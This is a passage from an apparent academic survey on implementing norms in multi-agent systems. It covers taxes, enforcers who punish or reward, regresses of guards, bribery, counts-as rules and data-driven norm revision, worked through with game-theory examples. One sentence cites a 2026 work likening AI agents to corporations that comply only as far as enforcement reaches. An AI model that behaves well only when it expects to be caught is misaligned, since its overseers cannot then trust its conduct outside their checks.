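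A simple method for the weaker task is to tax the agents so that every action costs the same, which leaves them with only their goals to consider. Every equilibrium that another tax produces also exists under this one, so if the objective fails in all of this tax's equilibria, no tax can achieve it. Checking them is still 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case any general method needs time that grows like an exponential of an exponential of the problem's size. These agents can use strategies with any finite amount of memory, whereas Bulling and Dastani's agents have finitely many strategies.

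The stronger task also depends on what kind of taxes the designer can use. A static tax charges the same amount for the same joint action in the same state, while a dynamic tax can depend on what happened before. Hyland and colleagues prove that dynamic taxes can achieve some objectives that static ones cannot.

A simple case shows one reason. An agent in room A can stay there or visit room B and come back. Its only goal is to keep its costs low, and the designer wants it never to enter B. Under a static tax, a single visit adds a one-off cost, which averages to zero over infinitely many rounds, so the agent has no reason to avoid the visit. A dynamic tax can raise the agent's average cost by charging it in every round after it has entered B. But, as in the harsh library, an agent that has already entered B once loses nothing by entering again. The designer can raise the tax after each further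 visit, but a scheme with a finite memory eventually runs out of higher rates.

Hyland and colleagues also characterise when the stronger task is possible. The designer must be able to solve the weaker one and to eliminate every undesirable equilibrium. To eliminate an equilibrium, a tax must make some agent prefer a different strategy, without requiring that agent to give up its goal. The preferences the tax creates must also be consistent. A tax cannot make a single agent prefer outcome A to B, B to C and C to A, although a cycle involving two or more agents is possible. When there are finitely many undesirable equilibria, these requirements are necessary and sufficient. The general problem is at least as hard as the weaker task. Hyland and colleagues conjecture that it is harder, but this remains an open question.

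All these results concern whether a designer can secure the desired behaviour completely. In *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, Najib and Perelli (2024) instead ask whether some scheme of rewards can improve the designer's payoff by more than a given amount. Their designer also has a payoff, averaged over an endless game, and can change only the incentives, using rewards that depend on the history of play. This question may be more useful for a library that cannot afford to prevent every late return.

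## Adding agents who punish and reward

Under perfect enforcement the payoffs change automatically, but most sanctions need somebody to impose them. A librarian has to notice the late book and charge the fine. Grossi and colleagues therefore add an enforcer to the game, an agent who can punish or reward the original agent. The enforcer makes its own choices, so the designer now has to get two agents to comply.

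### How the transformation works

Let *i* be the original agent and *j* the enforcer. The designer extends the tree as follows:

1. Every final state *w* becomes a state in which it is *j*'s turn to move.
2. Two new final states, (*w*, 1) and (*w*, 2), follow it.
3. An arrow labelled reward(*i*) leads from *w* to (*w*, 1), and an arrow labelled punish(*i*) leads from *w* to (*w*, 2).
4. If *i*'s payoff at *w* was *x*, its payoff is at least *x* at (*w*, 1) and less than *x* at (*w*, 2).

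The robot arm's tree grows from three states to seven. Moving *b* by itself ("+") used to pay 0 and moving the whole stack ("−") used to pay 1, but the arm's payoff now depends on the enforcer:

| What the arm did | Enforcer's action | Arm's payoff | Violation by the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "+" | reward | 1 | none |
| "+" | punish | 0 | *viol*(*j*) |
| "−" | reward | 1 | *viol*(*j*) |
| "−" | punish | 0 | none |

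The example follows the definition except that punishing an arm that has complied leaves its payoff at 0, while step 4 requires a number below 0.

Step 4 is also too weak to deter violations, because it compares the new payoff only with the old payoff at the same state. Cutting the payoff of "−" from 1 to 0.5 counts as a punishment, and leaving the payoff of "+" at 0 counts as a reward. An arm that expects these responses still moves the whole stack, because it gets 0.5 for doing so and 0 for complying. A designer needs a punished violator to get less than it would have got by complying, which is how Grossi and colleagues describe punishment in words.

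### Norms for the enforcer

The last column of the table comes from two new norms, which have the same form as the norm for the arm:

turn(*j*) ∧ *viol*(*i*) → [reward(*i*)]*viol*(*j*)

turn(*j*) ∧ ¬*viol*(*i*) → [punish(*i*)]*viol*(*j*)

Under enforcement norms, an enforcer commits a violation by rewarding a violator or punishing an agent that has complied. Boella and van der Torre (2008), in *Substantive and procedural norms in normative multiagent systems*, place these norms in a wider class of procedural norms, which address agents with a role in the normative system itself. Legal writers first discussed procedural norms for legislators, lawyers and policemen.

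Like any other norm in this framework, an enforcement norm only labels states. Whether the enforcer follows it depends on the enforcer's own payoffs, and the arm's behaviour depends on what it expects the enforcer to do:

| What the enforcer prefers | Response to "+" | Response to "−" | Arm's payoffs for "+" and "−" | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to follow both norms | reward | punish | 1 and 0 | "+" |
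| to avoid confrontation | reward | reward | 1 and 1 | either |
| to collect fines | punish | punish | 0 and 0 | either |
| to break both norms | punish | reward | 0 and 1 | "−" |

### Regimenting or paying the enforcer

Grossi and colleagues offer two remedies. The designer can regiment the enforcement norms by deleting the arrows that break them:

*R*reward(*i*)′ = *R*reward(*i*) − {(*w*, *w*′) : turn(*j*) ∧ *viol*(*i*) is true at *w* and *viol*(*j*) is true at *w*′}

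*R*punish(*i*)′ = *R*punish(*i*) − {(*w*, *w*′) : turn(*j*) ∧ ¬*viol*(*i*) is true at *w* and *viol*(*j*) is true at *w*′}

The 2009 paper prints these formulas with the two actions swapped. In that form they delete nothing, because neither punishing a violator nor rewarding a compliant agent ever leads to *viol*(*j*). The paper's diagram shows the intended result, in which the enforcer has only one possible action after each move by the arm. The arm gets 1 for "+" and 0 for "−", as under perfect enforcement. A computer program that deducts fines is an enforcer of this kind. The designer can often build one, even in an open system whose visitors the designer cannot program.

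The other remedy leaves the enforcer free to choose but gives it an incentive to choose correctly. The enforcer gets a payoff of 0 in states labelled *viol*(*j*) and 1 in all others, so it does better by punishing violations and rewarding compliance. An arm that foresees this complies. If punishing takes effort, the difference between the two payoffs has to outweigh that effort.

### Is mutual compliance the only equilibrium?

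Grossi and colleagues summarise the game with the paid enforcer in a small table. Here "+" means following the norms and "−" means breaking them, and each cell gives the arm's payoff first:

| | Enforcer: "+" | Enforcer: "−" |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: "+" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Arm: "−" | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

According to the paper, mutual compliance is the only Nash equilibrium. This is true of the table, because the enforcer does better with "+" whatever the arm does, and the arm's best reply to "+" is "+".

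But the table leaves out some of the enforcer's strategies. The enforcer might have to move after "+" or after "−", and its strategy has to cover both cases. With two possible actions in each, it has four strategies. The printed table includes only the strategy that follows both enforcement norms and the one that breaks both. The full game is:

| | Follow both norms | Always reward | Always punish | Break both norms |
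|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: "+" | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Arm: "−" | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the players do not choose at random, this game has three Nash equilibria:

- The arm complies and the enforcer follows both norms.
- The arm complies and the enforcer always rewards. The arm would get 1 by violating too, so it has no reason to switch.
- The arm violates and the enforcer always punishes. The arm would get 0 by complying too, and the enforcer already gets its highest payoff by punishing a violation.

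The third equilibrium depends on the enforcer planning to punish the arm even if it complies. Like the incumbent's plan to fight in the entry game, this plan doesn't lower the enforcer's payoff as long as the enforcer never has to carry it out. If the arm did comply, the enforcer would get 1 by rewarding it and 0 by punishing it, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. Subgame perfection also rules out always rewarding, because the enforcer would do better by punishing a violation. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both agents follow their norms.

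The game therefore satisfies *E* ⊆ *C* if the designer counts only subgame-perfect equilibria, but only *E* ∩ *C* ≠ ∅ if the designer counts all Nash equilibria. Correcting the example to fit the definition makes the equilibrium in which the arm violates more stable. If the arm's payoff when punished after complying is −1 instead of 0, an arm that expects punishment either way strictly prefers to violate.

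A designer can remove this equilibrium by changing the size of the punishments. Let *a* be the arm's payoff when the enforcer punishes it after compliance, and *b* its payoff when the enforcer punishes it after a violation. An equilibrium in which the arm violates exists exactly when *b* ≥ *a*. With *a* = −1 and *b* = −2, even an arm that expects punishment either way complies, and the enforcer then prefers to reward it. A flat fine cannot produce this result. If the enforcer subtracts the same amount *F* from the original payoff in both cases, the arm gets −*F* after complying and 1 − *F* after violating, so *b* is greater than *a* for any *F*. The designer has to limit what an enforcer can take from an agent with no violation on record, or make the enforcer confiscate the gain from a violation and add a penalty.

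### Checking and reacting

The enforcer in the tree always knows what the arm did. In practice, enforcers have to find out, which takes effort and is itself something that norms can regulate. In their 2006 paper, Grossi and colleagues accordingly divide enforcement norms into check norms and reaction norms. The norms that describe the behaviour the institution wants are its substantive norms. They give an example based on the allocation of donated organs in Spain:

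- **Substantive norm:** The National Transplant Organization may not use racial data in allocating organs to patients.
- **Check norm:** The inspecting authority should carry out random checks every two months.
- **Reaction norm:** If the allocation process uses racial data, the hospital has to pay a fine.

The substantive norm applies to the transplant organisation, but the hospital pays the fine. The fine can therefore deter violations only if the hospital has some control over how the organisation allocates organs.

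An institution can check for violations directly, through random inspections or constant watch like a referee's. It can also let agents report violations and then verify the reports, although it may need something like a tribunal for this. Grossi and colleagues mention that a sanction can compensate the victim as well as deter the offender. Compensation would give victims a reason to report violations and also to invent them, so the institution has to verify the reports.

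Checks make it harder to pay an enforcer correctly. Suppose an inspector can check on an agent at a cost of 2 and earns a bonus of 10 for each violation found. The agent gains 10 from a violation and keeps this gain even if the inspector detects it, but it then pays a fine of 50. If the agent always complied, the inspector would stop checking, and the agent would then start to violate. If the agent always violated, the inspector would always check, and the agent would then comply. The only equilibrium is one in which both choose at random:

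- The inspector checks with probability 10/50 = 20%. A violation is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 50 = 0 on average, which makes the agent indifferent between complying and violating.
- The agent violates with probability 2/10 = 20%, which makes the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking.

A larger fine reduces how often the inspector checks but does not change how often the agent violates. A larger bonus reduces violations without eliminating them, because an inspector who earns money only by finding violations will not look for them if there are none. Grossi and colleagues' example avoids this problem because the enforcer also receives a payoff for responding correctly to compliance. To do the same with inspections, the designer has to pay for the checks themselves, and so has to know whether the inspector carried them out.

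The choice between punishments and rewards also affects the enforcer's workload. *Monitoring and enforcement as a second-order guidance problem* (Sileno, Boer and van Engers, 2020) compares two contracts for a delivery. The first sets a price of $100 and a $9 penalty for lateness, and the second sets a price of $91 and a $9 bonus for punctuality. Under either contract, the supplier gets $100 for delivering on time and $91 for delivering late. But if 95 of 100 deliveries are on time, the enforcer has to impose five penalties under the first contract and pay 95 bonuses under the second.

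Sileno and colleagues accordingly prefer punishments when most agents comply anyway. The threat alone can be enough, so the enforcer can sometimes monitor less. They prefer rewards when the desired behaviour is hard to specify, when the burden of complying falls on a few agents, or when the designer expects general non-compliance. In their example, companies in a consortium have to tell one another about cyber-attacks, even though the information may be valuable to competitors. When a kind of attack is new, few companies are affected and nobody knows exactly what to report, so the consortium should reward those that share information. Once the attack is widespread and familiar, the consortium can punish companies that do not share, unless sharing is so burdensome that most would refuse.

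### The regress

The payment to the enforcer depends on the label *viol*(*j*), so someone has to find out whether the enforcer did its job. That agent needs norms and incentives too. Grossi and colleagues express the resulting regress in a formula:

Implement(*X*) = Enforce(*X* \ Regiment(*X*))

Here *X* is the set of norms that the designer wants to implement, and *X* \ Regiment(*X*) is what remains after removing the norms in Regiment(*X*). Enforce takes a set of norms and adds the norms that specify their enforcement, but leaves the empty set ∅ unchanged. Implementing norms therefore produces a set of norms that the designer has to implement in turn. The process is complete when the set is empty.

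The formula appears in both the 2006 and the 2009 paper, but Regiment(*X*) has different meanings. In 2006 it contains only the norms in *X* that the designer has regimented. Take a single norm *n*, that readers return books on time, and let *e*₁ be the norm that the librarian fines late readers. The librarian is a computer program that cannot fail to charge the fine, so *e*₁ is regimented. Applying the formula repeatedly gives:

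| Step | Set to implement | After removing regimented norms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {*n*} | {*n*} | {*n*, *e*₁} |
| 2 | {*n*, *e*₁} | {*n*} | {*n*, *e*₁} |
| 3 | {*n*, *e*₁} | {*n*} | {*n*, *e*₁} |

Readers can still be late, so *n* never counts as regimented, and each application of the formula adds its enforcement norm again. The formula therefore keeps producing the same set forever, even though the designer has nothing left to do.

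In the 2009 paper, Regiment(*X*) also contains norms that the system enforces automatically. Step 1 is the same. At step 2, *e*₁ is regimented, which makes the fines automatic, so *n* also belongs to Regiment(*X*). Removing both norms leaves the empty set, and the process stops.

Longer chains require another assumption. Suppose the librarian is a person, and a norm *e*₂ requires a computer program to cut the librarian's pay for every fine not charged. Then *e*₂ is regimented and *e*₁ is automatically enforced. But *n* is not automatically enforced, strictly speaking, since the librarian can accept a pay cut and let a friend off. Removing *e*₁ and *e*₂ leaves {*n*}, and the formula again produces {*n*, *e*₁} forever. The process stops only if the designer assumes that the librarian acts rationally and therefore always charges the fine. Grossi and colleagues in effect make this assumption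 when they call the arm's norm "perfectly enforced" by the paid enforcer.

The three ways of playing chess in the 2006 paper correspond to different numbers of enforcement levels:

| Set-up | What the designer regiments | What follows an illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| software board | the rules of chess | nothing, because players cannot make one |
| flawless automatic referee | the referee's duties | the referee always detects it and reacts |
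| human referee and contest committee | nothing | the referee should suspend the game and order the player to take the move back |

If the human referee fails to react, the committee has to annul the game, but it may also fail to act. Grossi and colleagues consider two levels reasonable for a chess contest, though not sufficient in an absolute sense.

Grossi and colleagues argue that one level of enforcement is enough in electronic institutions because the designer programs the enforcers. A state needs more levels because it cannot program its police officers, who have private goals. They add that their argument will fail if electronic institutions begin to hire outside agents as enforcers.

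A designer can also regiment only part of a level. Grossi and colleagues imagine a system that automatically sanctions police officers who see a driver speeding and do not issue a fine, but ignores officers who fail to check for speeding. They call this unrealistic. It would also give officers who dislike issuing fines a reason not to look, since they would avoid both the work and the sanction.

### Bribes and the cost of further levels

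An equilibrium analysis covers only the moves in the game tree, and a corrupt enforcer may use others. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, distinguishes the legal game, which contains only the strategies the rules allow, from the true game, which also contains the illegal ones. He rejects the claim that Nash equilibria enforce themselves, because in an equilibrium of the legal game, no player gains by switching to another legal strategy, but a player may still gain by switching to an illegal one.

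Bribery shows how this can undermine a paid enforcer. Suppose a smuggler gains €500 if a customs officer lets the goods through, and the officer loses a bonus of €200 by doing so. Any bribe between €200 and €500 leaves both better off. In general, let *v* be the value of an unpunished violation to the agent, *u* the value of compliance, and *L* what the enforcer loses by ignoring the violation. A bribe that benefits both exists whenever

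*v* − *u* > *L*

The officer must therefore stand to lose more than €500. If a supervisor catches only one corrupt officer in ten, the loss on being caught must exceed €5,000. An officer who is caught would then pay the supervisor up to that amount to keep quiet. If the supervisor's corruption is also discovered one time in ten, the supervisor must stand to lose more than €50,000. At this detection rate, the required loss grows tenfold with each further level, but it does not grow if detection is certain.

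### Ways to end the regress

Grossi and colleagues' formula ends the regress with a top level that the designer regiments or that works automatically. Hurwicz gives physical examples, such as devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by an unauthorised exit. He also mentions tribes in Washington state that left offenders on an island too far from shore to swim back. These punishments need no guard once they are in place. However, a tyre-slashing device damages the tyres of an ambulance driver in a hurry as well as those of a driver avoiding the fee, and somebody still has to decide whom to take to the island.

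Another option is a final level whose violations go unpunished. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a supreme court, whose rulings are final even if they violate a norm. They think that human institutions can accept this but that no designer of an electronic institution would.

Working backwards through the game shows that such an arrangement succeeds only if the agents at the final level want to follow the norm for its own sake. These agents do whatever they prefer. If they prefer to neglect their duties, the agents one level below face no sanction and can do the same, and so on down to the original agents. Hurwicz calls people who follow the norm for its own sake intervenors, guardians whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have the power and inclination to discourage it in others. He thinks they may be rare but do exist, for example among judges, and that well-functioning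 societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them.

Enforcers can also watch one another. In *Norm governed multiagent systems*, Boella and van der Torre (2003) assigned monitoring and sanctioning to "defender" agents and had normative systems watch over the defenders. In *Enforceable Social Laws*, Boella and van der Torre (2005) then separated the choice of a control system from the choice of the laws it enforces. According to Grossi and colleagues, Boella and van der Torre argue that the regress of enforcers needing further enforcers ends if they control each other and do not cooperate.

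A simple game shows why the second condition matters. Two enforcers, A and B, each choose whether to do their duty, which includes punishing the other for neglect. Doing one's duty costs 1 in effort, and being punished costs 3. Each cell gives A's payoff first:

| | B does its duty | B neglects it |
|---|---|---|
| A does its duty | −1, −1 | −1, −3 |
| A neglects it | −3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If two enforcers control each other and both do their duty, neither gains by stopping, so no third enforcer is necessary. But it is also an equilibrium for both to neglect their duty, and both prefer it. Mutual control by itself therefore satisfies only the weakest compliance criterion, even if the two enforcers never make an agreement.

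The designer can remove the bad equilibrium with a promise like those of Monderer and Tennenholtz. If one enforcer does its duty while the other neglects its own, the designer pays the first a bonus of 2. That enforcer then gets 1, compared with 0 if it also neglected its duty, so both do their duty and the designer never has to pay. This works only if the designer can verify the neglect. It also fails if the enforcers can make a binding agreement, since both would still prefer mutual neglect.

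Hurwicz describes a circle of three guards. Guard 1 guards a treasure and watches guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. He says that the circle works if watching a guard is enough to make that guard behave properly. Even then, it is possible that nobody watches anybody, but a single intervenor is enough to prevent this. If guard 2 is an intervenor and watches guard 1 even if nobody watches him, then guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, and guard 3 watches guard 2. The intervenor can be anywhere in the circle, whereas a hierarchy needs its reliable guard at the top.

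Free elections can complete a circle of enforcement on a larger scale. In Hurwicz's example, elected supervisors tolerate corrupt officials who are supposed to protect citizens from dangerous people. Those citizens can vote the supervisors out, which gives the supervisors a reason to make the officials do their work.

Hurwicz also thinks ambition can end the regress without elections or intervenors. He describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Unelected senior judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests and prosecutions. The sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption. A sting also solves part of the inspector's problem, because the people who stage the violation already know about it and can observe whether the enforcer responds.

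Whether these arrangements succeed depends on the people in the system and what they want. Hurwicz gives Prohibition in the United States as an example of failure, saying the authorities never effectively enforced it.

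## Changing the norms to reuse existing enforcement

Once a system has a working enforcer, a designer can sometimes change what the agents do by changing only the norms. Grossi and colleagues present this as a fourth way to implement norms. The enforcer already punishes the agent in states labelled *viol*(*i*) and rewards it in other states, so if the designer moves the label to a different state, the enforcer punishes the agent there instead.

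### Making both moves a violation

In the example from Grossi and colleagues, the designer wants the enforcer to punish the robot arm whatever it does. One way is to return to the original tree and replace the two enforcement norms with a norm against every reward:

turn(*j*) → [reward(*i*)]*viol*(*j*)

The designer then has to implement this norm from the beginning, for instance by setting new payoffs for the enforcer. A quicker way is to keep the existing enforcement norms and add a norm for the arm:

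*pre* → [+]*viol*(*i*)

Here *pre* means that *b* lies on *a*, nothing lies on *b* or *c*, and it is the arm's turn. As before, "+" is the move that puts *b* on *c*. The norm puts the label on w2, the state that the arm reaches by this move, which was formerly allowed. The state w3 already has the label, so both moves are now violations, and the enforcer may not reward either of them.

The method works because *viol*(*i*) is an intermediate concept, a term that links the conditions of some rules to the consequences in others. Lindahl and Odelstad (2006), in *Intermediate concepts in normative systems*, give the example of ownership, which links legal grounds, such as purchase, gift and inheritance, to legal consequences, such as a right to use the thing, a right to sell it and a duty to pay tax on it. Linking each of these three grounds directly to each of the three consequences takes nine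 rules, but using ownership takes only six. One more rule can then add a new ground with all three consequences. *Open and closed intermediaries in normative systems* (2006) also lists "contract", "possession" and "citizen". In the blocks world, the grounds of *viol*(*i*) are the arm's forbidden moves, and its consequences are the enforcer's duties.

A rule that supplies a ground often takes the form "A counts as B in context C", which the philosopher John Searle made famous. *Governing Governance* (King 2016) gives the example that a piece of paper with certain European Union symbols counts as money in the European Union. Similarly, the new norm for the arm makes moving *b* onto *c* count as a violation in this blocks world. The new norm leaves the enforcement norms as they are but changes when they apply.

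When a norm change makes an act count as an existing violation, every consequence of that violation applies to the act, including unwanted ones. For example, a library might fine readers for "misuse" and also bar them from borrowing for a month. If it decides that eating in the reading room counts as misuse, people who eat there lose their borrowing rights too, even if the library only wanted to fine them.

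### What the designer still has to change

Grossi and colleagues write that the designer gets the enforcement mechanisms "for free", but they point out that the enforcer's payoffs differ in the new tree. In the old tree, the enforcer got 1 for rewarding the arm after "+" and 0 for punishing it. These payoffs have to be swapped, because otherwise the enforcer would go on rewarding "+" and the new norm would have no effect on the arm. The designer can reuse the enforcement mechanism unchanged only if the enforcer's payoffs depend on the current labels. For example, a contract that pays an inspector for each correct response under the current rules needs no change, but one that lists the correct response to each action has to be rewritten.

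The designer also has to recompute the enforcer's own violation labels, using only those that the current norms require. Punishing the arm after "+" used to be a violation by the enforcer and was labelled as one. The enforcement norms no longer require that label, but they don't remove it, because a labelling constraint specifies only where labels must appear. If the old label stays, the enforcer commits a violation whether it punishes "+" or rewards it.

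A regimented enforcer can be harder to reuse than a paid one. If the designer regimented the old enforcement norms by deleting arrows, the enforcer can no longer punish the arm after "+". Its only remaining response is the reward, which the new label makes a violation. The designer has to restore the punishment arrow and delete the reward arrow.

### Moving the label from one action to the other

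Even with the right payoffs, the example does not make the arm comply. Both of the arm's moves are violations, so the system fails even the weakest compliance criterion. The arm gets 0 either way, so it has no reason to prefer one move to the other.

Suppose instead that the designer now wants *a* and *b* to stay together. The designer repeals the norm against moving the whole stack ("−"), adopts the norm against moving *b* by itself ("+"), and updates the enforcer's labels and payoffs. The enforcer then punishes "+" and rewards "−":

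| Moves that count as violations | Arm's payoff for "+" | Arm's payoff for "−" | What the arm does | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "−" (old norm) | 1 | 0 | "+" | yes |
| both (Grossi and colleagues' example) | 0 | 0 | either | it cannot |
| "+" (label moved) | 0 | 1 | "−" | yes |

In the last row, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for the arm to move the whole stack and for the enforcer to reward it. However, the arm preferred that move before there was any enforcement, so the designer could have achieved the same result by dismissing the enforcer.

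Reuse is more valuable when agents have different preferences. Suppose a town has a bridge and a tunnel, and an officer fines anyone who uses a closed crossing €20. Some drivers value the bridge €8 more than the tunnel, and others value the tunnel €5 more than the bridge. While workers repair the bridge, the town declares it closed and everyone takes the tunnel. When the workers move to the tunnel, the town declares that closed instead and everyone takes the bridge. The officer's instructions stay the same, and in each period some drivers comply only because of the fine.

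The size of the fine limits which action the designer can label a violation. A fine of €6 would keep everyone out of the tunnel, but drivers who gain €8 from the bridge would still use it. If *x* and *y* are an agent's payoffs from the two actions without enforcement, a fine *F* works whichever action is labelled only if *F* > |*x* − *y*| for every agent. The officer must also be able to detect the new violation. A camera on the bridge, for example, cannot detect drivers who use the tunnel.

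### Is this norm implementation?

Grossi and colleagues define norm implementation as making agents comply with a given set of norms, so a method that changes the norms does not fit this definition. Changing the norms also makes compliance too easy. The designer could remove the label from w3, and the arm would then comply even though it still moved the whole stack.

On the other side, Grossi and colleagues introduce the method as a way of obtaining "desired social outcomes". If the designer's real goal is an outcome, norms are a means to it, and adjusting them is as legitimate as adjusting a fine. But the designer then needs a test that does not refer to the norms. Let *O* be the set of plays with the desired outcome, fixed before any norm changes, and let *E* again be the set of equilibrium plays. The change succeeds if

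*E* ⊆ *O*

Removing the label from w3 passes this test only if the designer accepts the arm moving the whole stack. The original example also passes, because the desired outcome is that the enforcer punishes the arm, which it does after either move. This is close to implementation in economics, where the goal is a set of outcomes and the designer is free to choose the rules.

The example even fits the strict definition if the norm to be implemented is the one against every reward. That norm is addressed to the enforcer and stays fixed. The new norm for the arm changes the system so that the enforcer complies with the fixed one. The disadvantage is that the arm now commits a violation whatever it does. If the designer had implemented the norm against rewards directly, w2 would have no violation label, and the arm could still avoid a violation by choosing "+".

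Law often combines fixed and changeable norms in this way. King models multi-level systems in which, for example, national legislation has to respect directives and human rights charters. When a lower-level institution's rules break a higher-level norm, King's method finds a minimal set of counts-as rules to add, delete or modify so that the institution complies. The higher norms stay fixed, so the lower institution cannot comply by repealing them. King also formalises the rules that determine when a rule change is valid, for example that a government's vote counts as enacting it, and a designer subject to such rules cannot move a violation label at will.

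### Revising norms while the system is running

A designer may not know in advance which norms will produce the desired outcome. Researchers have therefore studied how to revise norms using data from the running system. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, classify revisions by the behaviour that they forbid. Let Viol(*N*) be the set of paths through the system that violate at least one norm in *N*. Replacing *N* with *N*′ is

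- a relaxation if Viol(*N*′) is a proper subset of Viol(*N*);
- a strengthening if Viol(*N*) is a proper subset of Viol(*N*′);
- an alteration in all other cases.

Forbidding the arm's second move as well is a strengthening, while moving the label from one move to the other is an alteration.

One of their examples is a 10-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The objective is that no car spends more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit needs at least 40. Raising the limit to 20 km/h would reduce the minimum to 30 minutes. They also suggest applying the old limit only in heavy traffic, but cars that obey it then would still spend too long on the road. They also mention cutting the fine to €5 so that more drivers break the limit, though the system would then meet its objective only because drivers violate the norm.

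*Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) automates the choice of revision. The program trains a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another, to estimate how likely the system is to meet its objectives when agents obey a norm, when they violate it and when the norm is switched off. The program disables or relaxes a norm if the system is more likely to meet its objectives without it, and relaxes the norm if the system is more likely to meet them when agents violate it. If obedience helps but violations are the most likely explanation for failure, the program strengthens or alters the norm.

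They tested this on simulated traffic in the German city of Eichstätt. The norms told self-driving cars which navigation service to use and junctions how to control traffic. The objectives were short travel times and fewer than four accidents a day. A configuration assigned a set of norms to each of four conditions, day or night in normal or extreme weather. The experiment used 84 of the 20,736 possible configurations and counted how many steps a search took to find an acceptable one. Two searches used what the network had learned, and three did not:

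| Required average probability of meeting the objectives | Acceptable configurations | Average steps with the network | Average steps without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 15 | 0.8 and 3.0 | 11.2 to 17.9 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 5.1 and 11.9 | 18.8 to 24.5 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 64.9 and 79.7 | 68.9 to 88.5 |

The network saved many steps at the two lower thresholds but few at the highest. The two best configurations differed more from the rest, and all the searches tried similar configurations first. Even these two met the objectives with an average probability of about 0.54, so revision could not make up for a limited choice of norms.

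A year later, in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, the same researchers (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) kept the norm fixed and revised only the fine. They simulated cars on a ring road with a speed limit, aiming for short trips and few halted cars. The possible fines were 0, 1, 2 and 3, and no driver would pay more than 2 to break the limit. The fine could differ across four conditions, light or heavy traffic with or without an obstacle, which gave 256 possible assignments. Their better method, which estimated how much the violation rate had to change, needed 5 steps on average to find a suitable assignment, compared with 31 for the best search that ignored such information.

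A fine of 3 gives every driver a reason to comply, but full compliance did not always achieve the objectives. In one scenario, three quarters of the drivers were cautious and the limit was 3 metres per second, about 11 km/h. Only 10 of the 256 assignments were good enough, and with light traffic and an obstacle, those 10 required between 9% and 17% of drivers to break the limit. A fine of 1 fits this range, because at most about 17% of drivers would speed and pay it, compared with up to 25% who would speed if there were no fine. The designer here changes only the enforcement, which is normally a way to implement a norm, but the aim is now to limit how many drivers speed rather than to make everyone comply.

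The ring-road method requires the designer to know what drivers are willing to pay. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs only records of past behaviour, each marked as good or bad for the system's objectives. The method generates variants of the current norm and picks the one with the highest accuracy, meaning the share of records in which good behaviour complies with the norm or bad behaviour violates it. Each norm is a prohibition with a starting condition and a deadline, such as "from kilometre 2, cars may not exceed 70 km/h until they reach kilometre 7".

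The experiment simulated a 10-kilometre motorway 100 times, each time with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly chosen speed norm. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norm, and the rest ignored it. A trip was good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second. Revision raised the average accuracy from 54% to 56% when the program could only weaken the norm, to 75% when it could only strengthen it, and to 78% when it could alter it freely. On new trips, recorded with no norm in force, altered norms were only 59% accurate, compared with 50% for the originals, so much of the improvement came from fitting the particular records used for revision.

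Accuracy measures how well the violation label picks out the bad trips, but not whether drivers will stop making them. The quarter of drivers who ignored the old norm may ignore the new one, and those who obey it will drive differently, so the old records may not predict the results well. The records can also lead to the wrong revision. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a speed limit that every driver obeys but that is so strict the road jams. All the recorded trips are then both compliant and bad, so the program can only propose stricter norms, even though relaxing the limit may be the remedy. They suggest collecting data under several norms, and possibly under none, before revising.

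## Choosing between preventing and deterring violations

For many norms, a designer can either remove the forbidden action or deter agents from taking it. According to the 2009 paper by Grossi and colleagues, people often assume that prevention makes a system more predictable but less flexible and efficient. How much each of these effects matters depends on the norm, the agents and the enforcers.

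### Reasons to prevent violations

Prevention is the safer choice when the designer knows little about the agents. It meets *P* ⊆ *C* whatever the agents want, whereas a fine deters only agents who value the violation at less than the fine. Prevention also protects against mistakes. A higher fine would not stop someone from pressing the wrong button by accident, because they have not weighed up the fine. Grossi and colleagues give such mistakes as a reason why policy makers often favour regimentation.

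Agents can also trust each other more when violations are impossible. If a marketplace holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, the buyer doesn't have to find out whether the seller is honest. Grossi and colleagues (2006) say that regimentation achieves the highest level of trust.

The designer should also ask whether a payment can make up for the violation, a distinction Bench-Capon draws in *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems*. A library fine may work as a fee that suits both sides, because the reader keeps the book longer and the library prefers the money to an unborrowed book on its shelves. A parking fine may compensate the authority even though drivers resent it. But if two trains travelling in opposite directions enter the same narrow tunnel, no payment makes up for the crash. The sanction then has to deter everyone. Bench-Capon notes that fines do this poorly because some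 people will always think the fine worth paying. Prison deters more people but costs the authority money. In such cases, prevention is better if the designer can block the action at an acceptable cost.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents and compares them to corporations, which tend to comply only as far as enforcement makes them. Societies respond with compliance departments that do not depend on profit, and they take options away from companies, for example by licensing, only where they cannot trust later enforcement to control the conduct.

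### Reasons to leave violations possible

For some norms, the designer cannot prevent violations and can only try to deter them. A library cannot make late returns impossible, and Grossi and colleagues say the same about tax evasion. Bench-Capon adds that legislatures in general cannot make actions impossible, whereas an electronic institution can grey out a forbidden option in a menu.

Even when prevention is possible, it can slow down everyone who complies. In the 2006 paper, Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that wants to rule out delivering damaged parcels. To do so, the courier would have to wait at each door while the addressee opens the parcel and checks that the contents are intact. Every delivery would take longer, and every addressee would have to be at home.

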